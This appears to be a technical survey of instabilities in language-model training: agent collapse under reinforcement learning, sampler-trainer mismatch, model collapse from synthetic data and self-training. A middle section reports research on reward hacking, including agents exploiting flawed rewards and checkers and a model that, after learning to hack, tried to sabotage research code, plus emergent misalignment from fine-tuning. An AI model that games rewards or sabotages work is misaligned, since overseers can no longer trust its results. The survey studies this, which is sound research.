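Agents that act over several turns fail in related ways. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) trained small language models on a two-armed bandit, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the slippery-grid navigation task FrozenLake and a simulated web shop. On the bandit and Sokoban, performance improved at first and then collapsed. The bandit agent's reasoning was varied early in training, but later it repeated the same phrases. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. The web-shop agent started with a high success rate and did not collapse.

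They looked for warning signs in the spread of rewards among repeated attempts at the same task. In three runs with PPO, the timing differed considerably:

| Task | Spread of rewards | Average reward | Spike in gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Drops at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Step 90 |
| Bandit | Lowest near step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Step 170 |
| Sokoban | Collapses near step 10 | Collapses near step 10 | Step 110 |

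There were about 50 steps of warning in the first two runs and none in the third. A fall in the spread is also ambiguous, because rewards become uniform when an agent succeeds every time. On FrozenLake, performance was already near its best when the spread dropped. The gradient spikes are less ambiguous, but Wang and colleagues found that runs seldom recovered after them.

On FrozenLake with PPO, training only on the 75 percent of tasks with the most varied rewards delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and training only on the top half prevented it for the whole run. This shows that the choice of tasks affects stability, but not what causes the gradients to spike.

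Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found a failure that entropy does not reveal. An agent's reasoning can vary between attempts at one task while hardly depending on which task it is, a condition they call template collapse. If X is everything the agent has seen and Z is its reasoning, the total entropy of the reasoning splits into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

The conditional entropy H(Z | X) measures how much the reasoning varies within one task, and the mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much it depends on the task. An agent that ignores the task and picks one of eight stock passages at random has a conditional entropy of log 8 and zero mutual information.

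This dependence can be estimated by calculating how probable each piece of reasoning would have been under every prompt in the batch, then counting how often the true prompt gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts and fully generic reasoning, this would happen 1.6 percent of the time. In training, the measure fell well before the success rate did, while conditional entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best version of the measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. The measure is therefore a better warning sign than entropy, but still a fairly weak predictor.

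Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to a weak reward signal. When all attempts at a task earn similar rewards, the reward part of the gradient is small, while the parts from the KL penalty and entropy bonus stay about the same size. They prove that the reward part is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards. However, this bound does not directly apply to GRPO in its usual form, which divides by that standard deviation and so cancels the factor unless all rewards are equal.

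An equilibrium calculation supports part of this explanation. With a KL penalty of strength β and an entropy bonus of strength α, the best policy is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(α + β)) × exp(r(y)/(α + β)).

In an example with two equally common tasks and two lines of reasoning, the reference model uses the suitable line 90 percent of the time. If both lines earn the same reward and α = β, the optimum uses the suitable line only 75 percent of the time. Mutual information falls from 0.37 to 0.13, while conditional entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.56. This pattern matches template collapse, but the entropy bonus alone causes it. A KL penalty by itself would restore the reference model's reasoning, which depends on the task. The change is also smooth in α.

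The experiments leave the role of the two regularizers uncertain. Changing their strength mostly altered entropy and rarely raised mutual information, which fits poorly with the idea that the regularizers erase the dependence on the task. Selecting tasks with varied rewards had a clearer effect, raising the average peak success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO from 67.6 to 74.5 percent across four tasks. With GRPO the average gain was 3.7 points, although success on FrozenLake fell. The advantage also disappeared on FrozenLake when the environment became highly random, presumably because much of the variation in reward then came from luck.

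This kind of failure can happen even while the score improves. *EvoTrainer* (2026) describes a software-engineering agent whose validation score rose from 29.7 to 33.3 percent while its average number of turns per task more than doubled, to 76. Degenerate trajectories, such as long repetitive attempts that earned no reward, rose from 23 to 194. *EvoTrainer* also calls this an Echo Trap, although the score had not collapsed.

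### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Runs can also collapse because developers usually generate answers with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. The two programs round numbers differently, so the same weights give slightly different token probabilities. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, trace much of the resulting instability to a common 16-bit number format that keeps few digits of precision. Switching to FP16, a 16-bit format that keeps more digits, largely removed the mismatch. The higher-precision final layer that raised Khatri and colleagues' fitted ceiling addresses the same problem.

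Small differences accumulate over an answer. If the errors in each token's log-probability are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 0.02, the total for a 10,000-token answer is typically off by about 2, and an importance weight that corrected for this would have a mean square of about 55. Most GRPO programs do not correct for the difference, because they compute both probabilities in the clipping ratio with the training software. As a result, the average update is no longer the gradient of the expected return. This is an optimizer instability in a strict sense, since the objective and the best policy are unchanged. The oscillator model of GRPO represents old data but not this kind of error, which is present even when the data are fresh.

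### The onset of reward hacking

In reward hacking, a model earns reward in a way the developer did not intend. The training reward therefore stays high or rises, which suggests that training now favors a different solution. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, were early to claim that such changes can be phase transitions. They trained agents on flawed rewards in four environments, including traffic control and blood-sugar management, and varied the agents' capability by changing network size, training time and other factors. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In some cases, the true reward fell sharply once capability passed a threshold.

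In one traffic task, the agent controls a car joining a highway. The developer wants short journey times, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merge into the traffic, while those with larger networks stop on the ramp because this keeps the many cars on the highway moving fast.

Pan and colleagues define a phase transition as a qualitative shift in behavior at a capability threshold. They compare separately trained agents and do not take a large-system limit. The free energy formula for regret suggests one possible mechanism, if regret is measured with the flawed reward. If hacking lowers this regret but has a higher learning coefficient than the honest policy, the posterior switches to hacking once there are enough trajectories. The formula does not give a threshold in network size, because changing the network changes both learning coefficients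 and may determine whether the network can represent the hack at all.

Hacking can also appear suddenly during one run without any threshold. Suppose a checker accepts 90 percent of a model's honest answers and every answer that uses an exploit, and one parameter controls the exploit's share e. Under plain policy gradient,

de/dt = 0.1 e²(1 − e)².

This is the escape equation for rare success, slowed tenfold because the exploit adds only 0.1 to the reward. The frequency of a rare exploit therefore goes through the same long plateau and rapid climb. The average reward rises only from 0.90 to 1 over the whole run, so the reward curve barely shows the change. As with rare correct answers, a developer could predict the climb only by measuring the exploit's frequency while it was still low.

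Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) examined what else changes when a model learns to hack its reward. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, through synthetic documents or instructions, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be hacked. At the point where the model learned to hack, its scores on several tests of broader misbehavior rose sharply, although training had not rewarded that behavior. In one test, the model tried to sabotage research code in 12 percent of cases.

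Hacking and broader misbehavior rose together, but this does not mean that the amount of hacking determines the amount of misbehavior. When MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models with an instruction saying that hacking was acceptable in that setting, the models still hacked more than 99 percent of the time, yet broader misbehavior was 75 to 90 percent lower than without the instruction. A theory based only on the success rate, or only on the share of hacked answers, would not distinguish between runs with and without the instruction. It would need at least one more variable for how training on the programming tasks changes behavior elsewhere.

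The experiment shows that hacking can spread in realistic environments, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. The researchers gave the model knowledge of the hacks and chose environments where the hacks would work. Both choices make hacking more frequent at the start, and the escape equation suggests that this would make the spread start earlier.

### Emergent misalignment with a fixed dataset

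Broad misbehavior can also emerge in supervised fine-tuning. When developers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, it may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Because the dataset in supervised fine-tuning is fixed, researchers can compare these cases with reinforcement learning to judge what its feedback adds.

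Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, looked for rapid changes during this kind of fine-tuning. They measured how much the distribution of a model's answers changed over training. They also defined order parameters in plain English, such as whether an answer is aligned with human values or how wordy it is, and had a second language model score the answers on each one. This let them calculate how much of the total change each order parameter captured. For example, if the answers before and after the transition differ by 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their alignment labels differ by 0.2, alignment captures a quarter of the change.

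The behavior changed after gradient size peaked, so a gradient spike does not reliably mark when behavior changes, here as in the agent runs. Arnold and Lörch's method describes a transition in detail but does not derive one from a free energy. They observe a dynamical transition, and whether a Bayesian transition underlies it is an open question. Singular learning theory could in principle address that question, since the data are fixed.

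An order parameter can jump even when nothing inside the model changes abruptly. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) fine-tuned five language models on ten sentences whose correct last word had a near-synonym, such as "shame" and "guilt". Their order parameter combines the predicted probabilities with the similarity of the words' embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model. On some sentences, it jumped within a single gradient step. To test whether the embeddings had reorganized, they froze them, and the jumps remained.

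They conclude that the jumps come from the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. If the correct word's score goes from 3 below its competitor's to 3 above it, its share of their combined probability rises from 5 to 95 percent. A large step, or several small ones between measurements, then looks like a jump. The experiments cover only a narrow task, but measurements of hacking or misalignment also depend on output probabilities, so plotting the log-odds of a behavior would show whether it had been rising steadily.

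These results show that behavior can change rapidly and broadly without feedback. In the simple equations, feedback mainly affects the delay before the change, which depends much more on the behavior's starting frequency in reinforcement learning than in supervised training. If a very rare behavior were ten times as common at the start, the supervised delay would fall by only 2.3 time units, but the delay under plain policy gradient would fall to about a tenth of its original length. One could test this by training copies of a model that differ only in how often they initially hack, some on a fixed set of hacked answers and others by reinforcement learning.

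## Learning from model-generated data

A model can also train on its own output without any reward. Developers sometimes do this on purpose, by training one model on another's text, and sometimes by accident, by collecting web pages that earlier models wrote. Without a score to separate good outputs from bad ones, each model learns the sampling errors of the one before it. Shumailov and colleagues named the resulting decline "model collapse" in work first circulated in 2023 and published in final form in 2024. In their experiments, each model trained only on the previous model's output, and the rarer kinds of output disappeared over successive rounds. Later research is mostly about how fast this happens and what prevents it.

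### A token distribution re-estimated from itself

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reduces the problem to predicting the next token after one fixed context, so the model is a list of token probabilities. In each round, the model generates n tokens, and their frequencies become the next model's probabilities, as they would under exact training on cross-entropy. If a token with probability 0.2 appears 23 times in 100 samples, its new probability is 0.23, and it has no tendency to return to 0.2 in later rounds.

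The expected frequency of a token always equals its current probability, so the average over many runs never changes. Diversity does change. One can measure it by D = 1 − Σ pᵢ², the chance that two tokens drawn from the model differ. Two draws from the new model land on the same training sample with probability 1/n, and then they cannot differ. Otherwise they land on two separate samples, which were independent draws from the old model. The expected diversity after m rounds is therefore

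(1 − 1/n)^m D₀.

With n = 100, it halves every 69 rounds. Eventually one token fills the whole training set, and after that no other token can return. A token's expected probability stays at its starting value pᵢ, and every run ends with that probability at 0 or 1, so token i is the one left in a fraction pᵢ of runs.

A state that a process can enter but not leave is called absorbing. Noise alone drives the token process, and it vanishes once a single token is left, so that state is absorbing. It is not an equilibrium in the sense of the earlier sections, because a system in a Gibbs distribution keeps moving, while the token process stops. The starting point sets the probability that each token is the one left. The expected change is zero everywhere, so no energy favors one token, and a free energy calculation could not predict which one remains.

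For two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and n = 100, Seddik and colleagues' bounds put the expected time to total collapse between 64 and about 3,200 rounds. A standard approximation from population genetics, where the same process describes competing gene variants, gives about 100 rounds. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove that a word that occurred c times in the original data survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − exp(−c/k). A word that occurred 100 times therefore has at least a 63 percent chance of surviving 100 rounds.

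Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting is slow, while Seddik and colleagues expect it to be fairly quick. They differ mainly over what n stands for. A corpus contains an enormous number of words, but any particular context may occur only a few times, so a model could forget what follows a rare phrase long before it forgets any common word. Real networks constantly generalize between contexts, which might slow forgetting, but neither calculation includes this.

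The average over runs can also be badly misleading. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) consider a normal distribution with known mean whose variance is re-estimated from n samples in each round. They prove that the variance tends to zero in probability, while the mean squared error of the variance estimate after T rounds is (1 + 2/n)^T − 1, in units of the squared original variance. With n = 100 and T = 1,000, a typical run keeps about 0.004 percent of its original variance, yet the mean squared error is about 400 million because a few runs have enormous variances. Papers that define collapse as exploding error are therefore describing these rare runs, while papers that define it as vanishing diversity are describing typical ones.

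### Old data, new data and larger samples

Most remedies either keep information about the real distribution in the training set or reduce the noise that each round adds. Estimating the mean of a normal distribution with known variance is simple enough that the remedies can be compared exactly. In the table, 1 unit of data is the size of the original data set, and 1 unit of error is the mean squared error from training on that set alone.

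| Training data in each round | Data in the tenth round | Long-run error |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output only | 1 | Grows by 1 per round |
| Latest model's output only, doubled in size each round | 512 | 2 |
| Original data and all output so far | 10 | 1.64 |
| Original data and an equal amount of the latest output | 2 | 1.33 |
| Fresh real data and an equal amount of the latest output | 2 | 0.67 |
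| The same, with weight 0.618 on the real data | 2 | 0.62 |

The second row illustrates a result of Xu and colleagues. Each round adds an independent error of one over its sample size, so the total error stays finite only if these terms have a finite sum. If the sample size grows in proportion to the round number t, the total error still grows like log t. Xu and colleagues extend this result to a broad class of models under mild conditions. Sample sizes must grow faster than linearly, as t^(1+s) for some s > 0, when the estimates are unbiased or nearly so, and faster still when the bias is substantial.

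Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied accumulation, the third row. The expected test error in linear regression then stays bounded however many rounds follow, and experiments with language models and image generators also avoided collapse, as *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) reports. This is because later batches make up a smaller share of the pool. The tenth batch of output, for example, is only a tenth of it, so its noise has little effect on the model. In the token model with n = 100, accumulation would remove less than 1 percent of the first model's diversity over an unlimited number of rounds. But it doesn't make the model better, since the error of 1.64 is above the 1 that the original data alone would give.

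Keeping old samples prevents total collapse, but it also makes early chance imbalances permanent, as in the earlier example of two equally good answers. These imbalances are larger when the initial pool is smaller.

Bertrand and colleagues (2024) kept the original data and added only the latest model's output, as in the fourth row. They proved that retraining is stable if the first model is accurate enough and the share of synthetic data is small enough. The token model has no such threshold. Seddik and colleagues' exact formula for diversity implies that the long-run sampling variance is 1.33 times that of the real data with equal amounts of synthetic and real data, and approaches only 1.5 times as the synthetic share goes to 100 percent. A token model can represent every distribution and fits its data exactly, whereas real networks also make fitting errors, which the next round may amplify.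 A limit on the synthetic share is therefore more plausible for real networks.

Seddik and colleagues recommend using exponentially less synthetic than real data, based on an upper bound on how far later models move from the first one. This recommendation seems too strict even for their own model. With 65 possible tokens and 10,000 real samples, the variance formula gives an expected distance, summed over tokens, below 0.06 for any amount of synthetic data, whereas their bound guarantees this for only one synthetic sample. When they trained small transformers on the characters of Shakespeare's plays, models trained only on synthetic text moved steadily away from the first model, while those trained on a mixture of real and synthetic text stayed close to it.

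### Weighting fresh data

The last two rows of the table have errors below 1 because the latest model retains some information from earlier real data. He and colleagues analyze this case, where each round brings n fresh real samples but the earlier ones are no longer available, for example because a privacy law required their deletion. The model's output contains no information beyond what the earlier real samples supplied, and a developer who could keep all the real data would do better.

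If the real data get weight w and the ratio of real to synthetic samples is k, the long-run error for the mean is

[w² + (1 − w)² k] / (2w − w²),

which is lowest at w = (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2. For k = 1 this is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Pooling the two sets without weights is never optimal. At k = 1 it costs little, but with a hundred synthetic samples for every real one, pooling gives an error of 0.50 and the best weight, about 0.095, gives 0.095. To use that weight, a developer has to know which samples are synthetic.

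For the covariance of the distribution, He and colleagues find a threshold. The expected squared error is finite only if

w > 1 − √((m − 1)/(m + 1)),

where m is the number of synthetic samples per round. With m = 100, the real data need a weight of just under 1 percent. This is a threshold in an average, like the exploding error in Xu and colleagues' example. In one dimension, the estimated variance settles into a steady distribution at any positive weight, because the real data keep pulling it back. Below the threshold that distribution has such a heavy tail that its expected square is infinite, but a typical run looks unremarkable on both sides. Someone watching a single run would not notice the transition.

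### Stable signals

These results concern noise from finite samples. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, published in July 2026, leaves the noise out and studies how retraining corrects an error that is already there. Retraining is known to reach a performatively stable point when a model has little influence on its data. Hardt considers strong influence, and assumes that after deployment of a predictor h the average outcome for input x is

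α f\*(x) + β h(x).

The function f\* is the stable signal, a part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. On a video platform, f\* might be a video's quality, while h is its predicted watch time. The prediction affects actual watch time because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently.

Retraining with squared loss and a penalty δ on the squared size of the predictions gives the update

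f_new = (α f\* + β f_old) / (1 + δ).

Retraining with a penalty δ converges whenever 1 + δ exceeds |β|, and its limit is α f\*/(1 + δ − β), a multiple of the stable signal f\*. With α = 1 and β = 3, retraining without a penalty triples any deviation each round. With δ = 3, the deviation shrinks by a quarter each round and the predictions settle at f\*. Developers normally use such a penalty to reduce overfitting, but in this model it limits feedback.

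Hardt argues that retraining therefore preserves the ranking of alternatives, even if it distorts the absolute numbers. This holds when the feedback is equally strong for all inputs, but Hardt's formula for unequal feedback shows that the ranking can change. Suppose two videos have stable components 0.10 and 0.12, but the display effect β is 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 1.0 and 0.24, so the video with the smaller stable component ranks first.

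For language models, the stable signal is the distribution P\* of real text. If a share λ of each round's training data comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh real text, exact training multiplies the remaining error P − P\* by λ each round. With 10 percent fresh text, the error halves in about seven rounds. The fresh share can shrink over time and the error will still go to zero, as long as the sum of the fresh shares over all rounds is infinite. A fresh share of 1/(t + 1) in round t = 1, 2, 3, … meets this condition. With a fresh share of 1/(t + 1)², the sum is finite and half of the initial error remains forever.

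Accumulation looks much worse in this analysis. Hardt proves that when each round adds r units of real text and g units of generated text to a permanent pool, the error after t rounds falls only as t^(−r/(r+g)). If 10 percent of the added text is real, halving the error eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds. The pool averages out new sampling noise, but it also preserves the first model's errors. Which effect matters more depends on whether the first model was trained on good or poor data.

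The theorems assume that training finds the exact optimum for each context and that every relevant context stays in the data. The pool result also requires all batches to have the same mix of contexts. With no fresh text, λ is 1 and retraining doesn't change the model, so every model is performatively stable. But in Seddik and colleagues' token process, the same training set-up ends in total collapse. Hardt's results explain why a little real text can keep a long series of models from drifting, but they leave out sampling noise, so they can't be used to work out how much data each round needs.

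### Selection as reward optimization

A model trained only on its own output can still improve by chance. In Xu and colleagues' example of estimating a mean, re-estimating it from a synthetic sample as large as the original reduces the error about 35 percent of the time. Larger synthetic samples raise this probability toward one half, but never above it. A developer who could tell which of the two estimates was better could improve the model by keeping that one.

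The same applies to individual outputs. If a filter keeps output y with probability h(y), and the next model reproduces the distribution of what is left, then after k rounds

p_k(y) ∝ p₀(y) h(y)^k.

This is the tilted policy from the section on KL penalties, with log h(y) as the reward and 1/k as the penalty strength β. Repeated filtering therefore optimizes a reward, even though no step computes a policy gradient. It also raises the same concern about outputs that fool the filter.

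Suppose the filter accepts 65 percent of correct answers and 35 percent of wrong ones. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, so a model that starts at 1 percent correct passes 50 percent in the eighth round. Whether accuracy rises or falls depends only on whether the filter accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, as with noisy checkers in GRPO.

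With finite samples, a correct answer can disappear by chance even when the filter favors it, and the filter cannot restore it because it only selects from outputs that occur. If a training set contains a single correct answer, the filter above gives it about 1.86 copies on average in the next set, but the answer still eventually disappears 25 percent of the time. With acceptance rates of 52 percent for correct answers and 48 percent for incorrect ones, it disappears 85 percent of the time. The filter also does not preserve variety among outputs it accepts equally often. Once nearly all answers are correct, their relative frequencies drift just as the tokens did, until one correct answer has replaced the others.

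A different threshold appears when the next model learns a rule from the filtered data instead of copying their distribution. Suppose a share e of synthetic labels is wrong, and a verifier keeps correct labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. Most of the kept labels are correct if

e < φ / (φ + ψ).

If the label errors are random, a simple classifier with unlimited data averages them out. It learns the right rule below this threshold and the reversed rule above it. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) derives conditions of this kind for linear classifiers. With φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.3, the classifier can learn the right rule when up to 75 percent of labels are wrong before verification, compared with 50 percent without the verifier.

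The sharp jump depends on the classifier predicting the majority label. If 70 percent of labels are wrong, filtering with the same verifier leaves a set in which 56 percent of labels are right. The ideal classifier gets every case right after training on that set, but a language model that reproduces the distribution would be right 56 percent of the time and would need more rounds. In either case, errors that many samples share do not average out, such as a systematic error that the model and the verifier both make.

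### Replica analysis one round at a time

In classical self-training, a classifier labels new inputs and the next classifier trains on those labels. The statistical mechanics of learning can be applied here because the data in each round are fixed once the previous classifier is known. *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* (Takahashi, 2022) analyzes this case for inputs drawn from two Gaussian clusters.

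The first classifier trains on correctly labeled examples. In every later round, the current classifier labels a new batch of inputs, and the next one minimizes a convex loss on these pseudo-labels plus a penalty on the squared size of its weights. The labels can be hard, meaning 0 or 1, or soft, meaning probabilities. Input dimension and batch size go to infinity together. The probability of a whole sequence of classifiers is a product of Gibbs distributions, one per round:

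p(θ₀ | labeled data) × Π p(θₜ | batch t, θₜ₋₁).

Takahashi takes the temperature to zero in each factor, which leaves only the minimizer of that round's loss. Each round's normalizing constant depends on the previous round's parameters, so the product of the factors is not a single Gibbs distribution with a known energy. The replica method therefore needs a separate set of copies for each round, and one copy from each round supplies the labels for the next.

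Four of the resulting order parameters are familiar from the perceptron theories or close to them: the length of the weight vector, its overlap with the line between the two cloud centers, the bias, and the response of the weights to a small change in the loss. The fifth is new and links the rounds. It is the overlap between the current weights and the previous ones,

Rₜ = (1/N) Σ wₜ,ᵢ wₜ₋₁,ᵢ,

where N is the input dimension. The calculation needs it because the old classifier determines the label of each input that the new one has to fit. Overlaps with still earlier rounds are not needed, partly because each batch is new. If the classifier relabeled the same inputs every time, its weights would already be correlated with the noise in them, and the theory would have to track more of the past.

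Takahashi finds two ways for self-training to work. With only a few rounds, it works best to make large updates, use fairly hard labels and discard inputs on which the classifier is unsure. With many rounds, soft labels and a weak penalty are better, because the classifier improves through many small changes that pick up very little noise. When the two classes are about equally common, the final accuracy comes close to that of training with the true labels.

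A classifier can improve by fitting its own guesses because the inputs contain new information, even though the labels do not. Consider a simplified version with very large batches, squared loss and soft labels. The two centers lie at distance 1 from the origin on opposite sides, and the noise has variance 0.5 in every direction. The inputs then have an average square of 1.5 along the line between the centers and 0.5 in all other directions. A penalty of 0.1 multiplies the weights' component along that line by 1.5/1.6 per round and the other components by 0.5/0.6, so all the weights shrink, but the useful component shrinks more slowly. If the cosine between the weights and the right direction starts at 0.5, it reaches 0.9 after 11 rounds, and the error rate falls from 24 to 10 percent. The best possible rate is 7.9 percent. Without a penalty, the new classifier would copy the old one, as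 in Hardt's model without fresh text.

Self-training does much worse when one class is far more common than the other, because the weights and the bias get out of proportion over many rounds. Takahashi proposes fixing the bias at its initial value and moving gradually from soft to hard labels. The equations predict that this nearly restores the accuracy of supervised training. All these results are predictions from the replica method, not theorems. The method is usually reliable for convex problems, and each round is a convex problem given the previous one.

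The inputs in this theory come from the same two clouds whatever the classifier does. A language model that writes its own questions as well as its answers would also change the input distribution. The order parameters would then have to describe that distribution too, and the outside structure that corrects the classifier's errors could drift.
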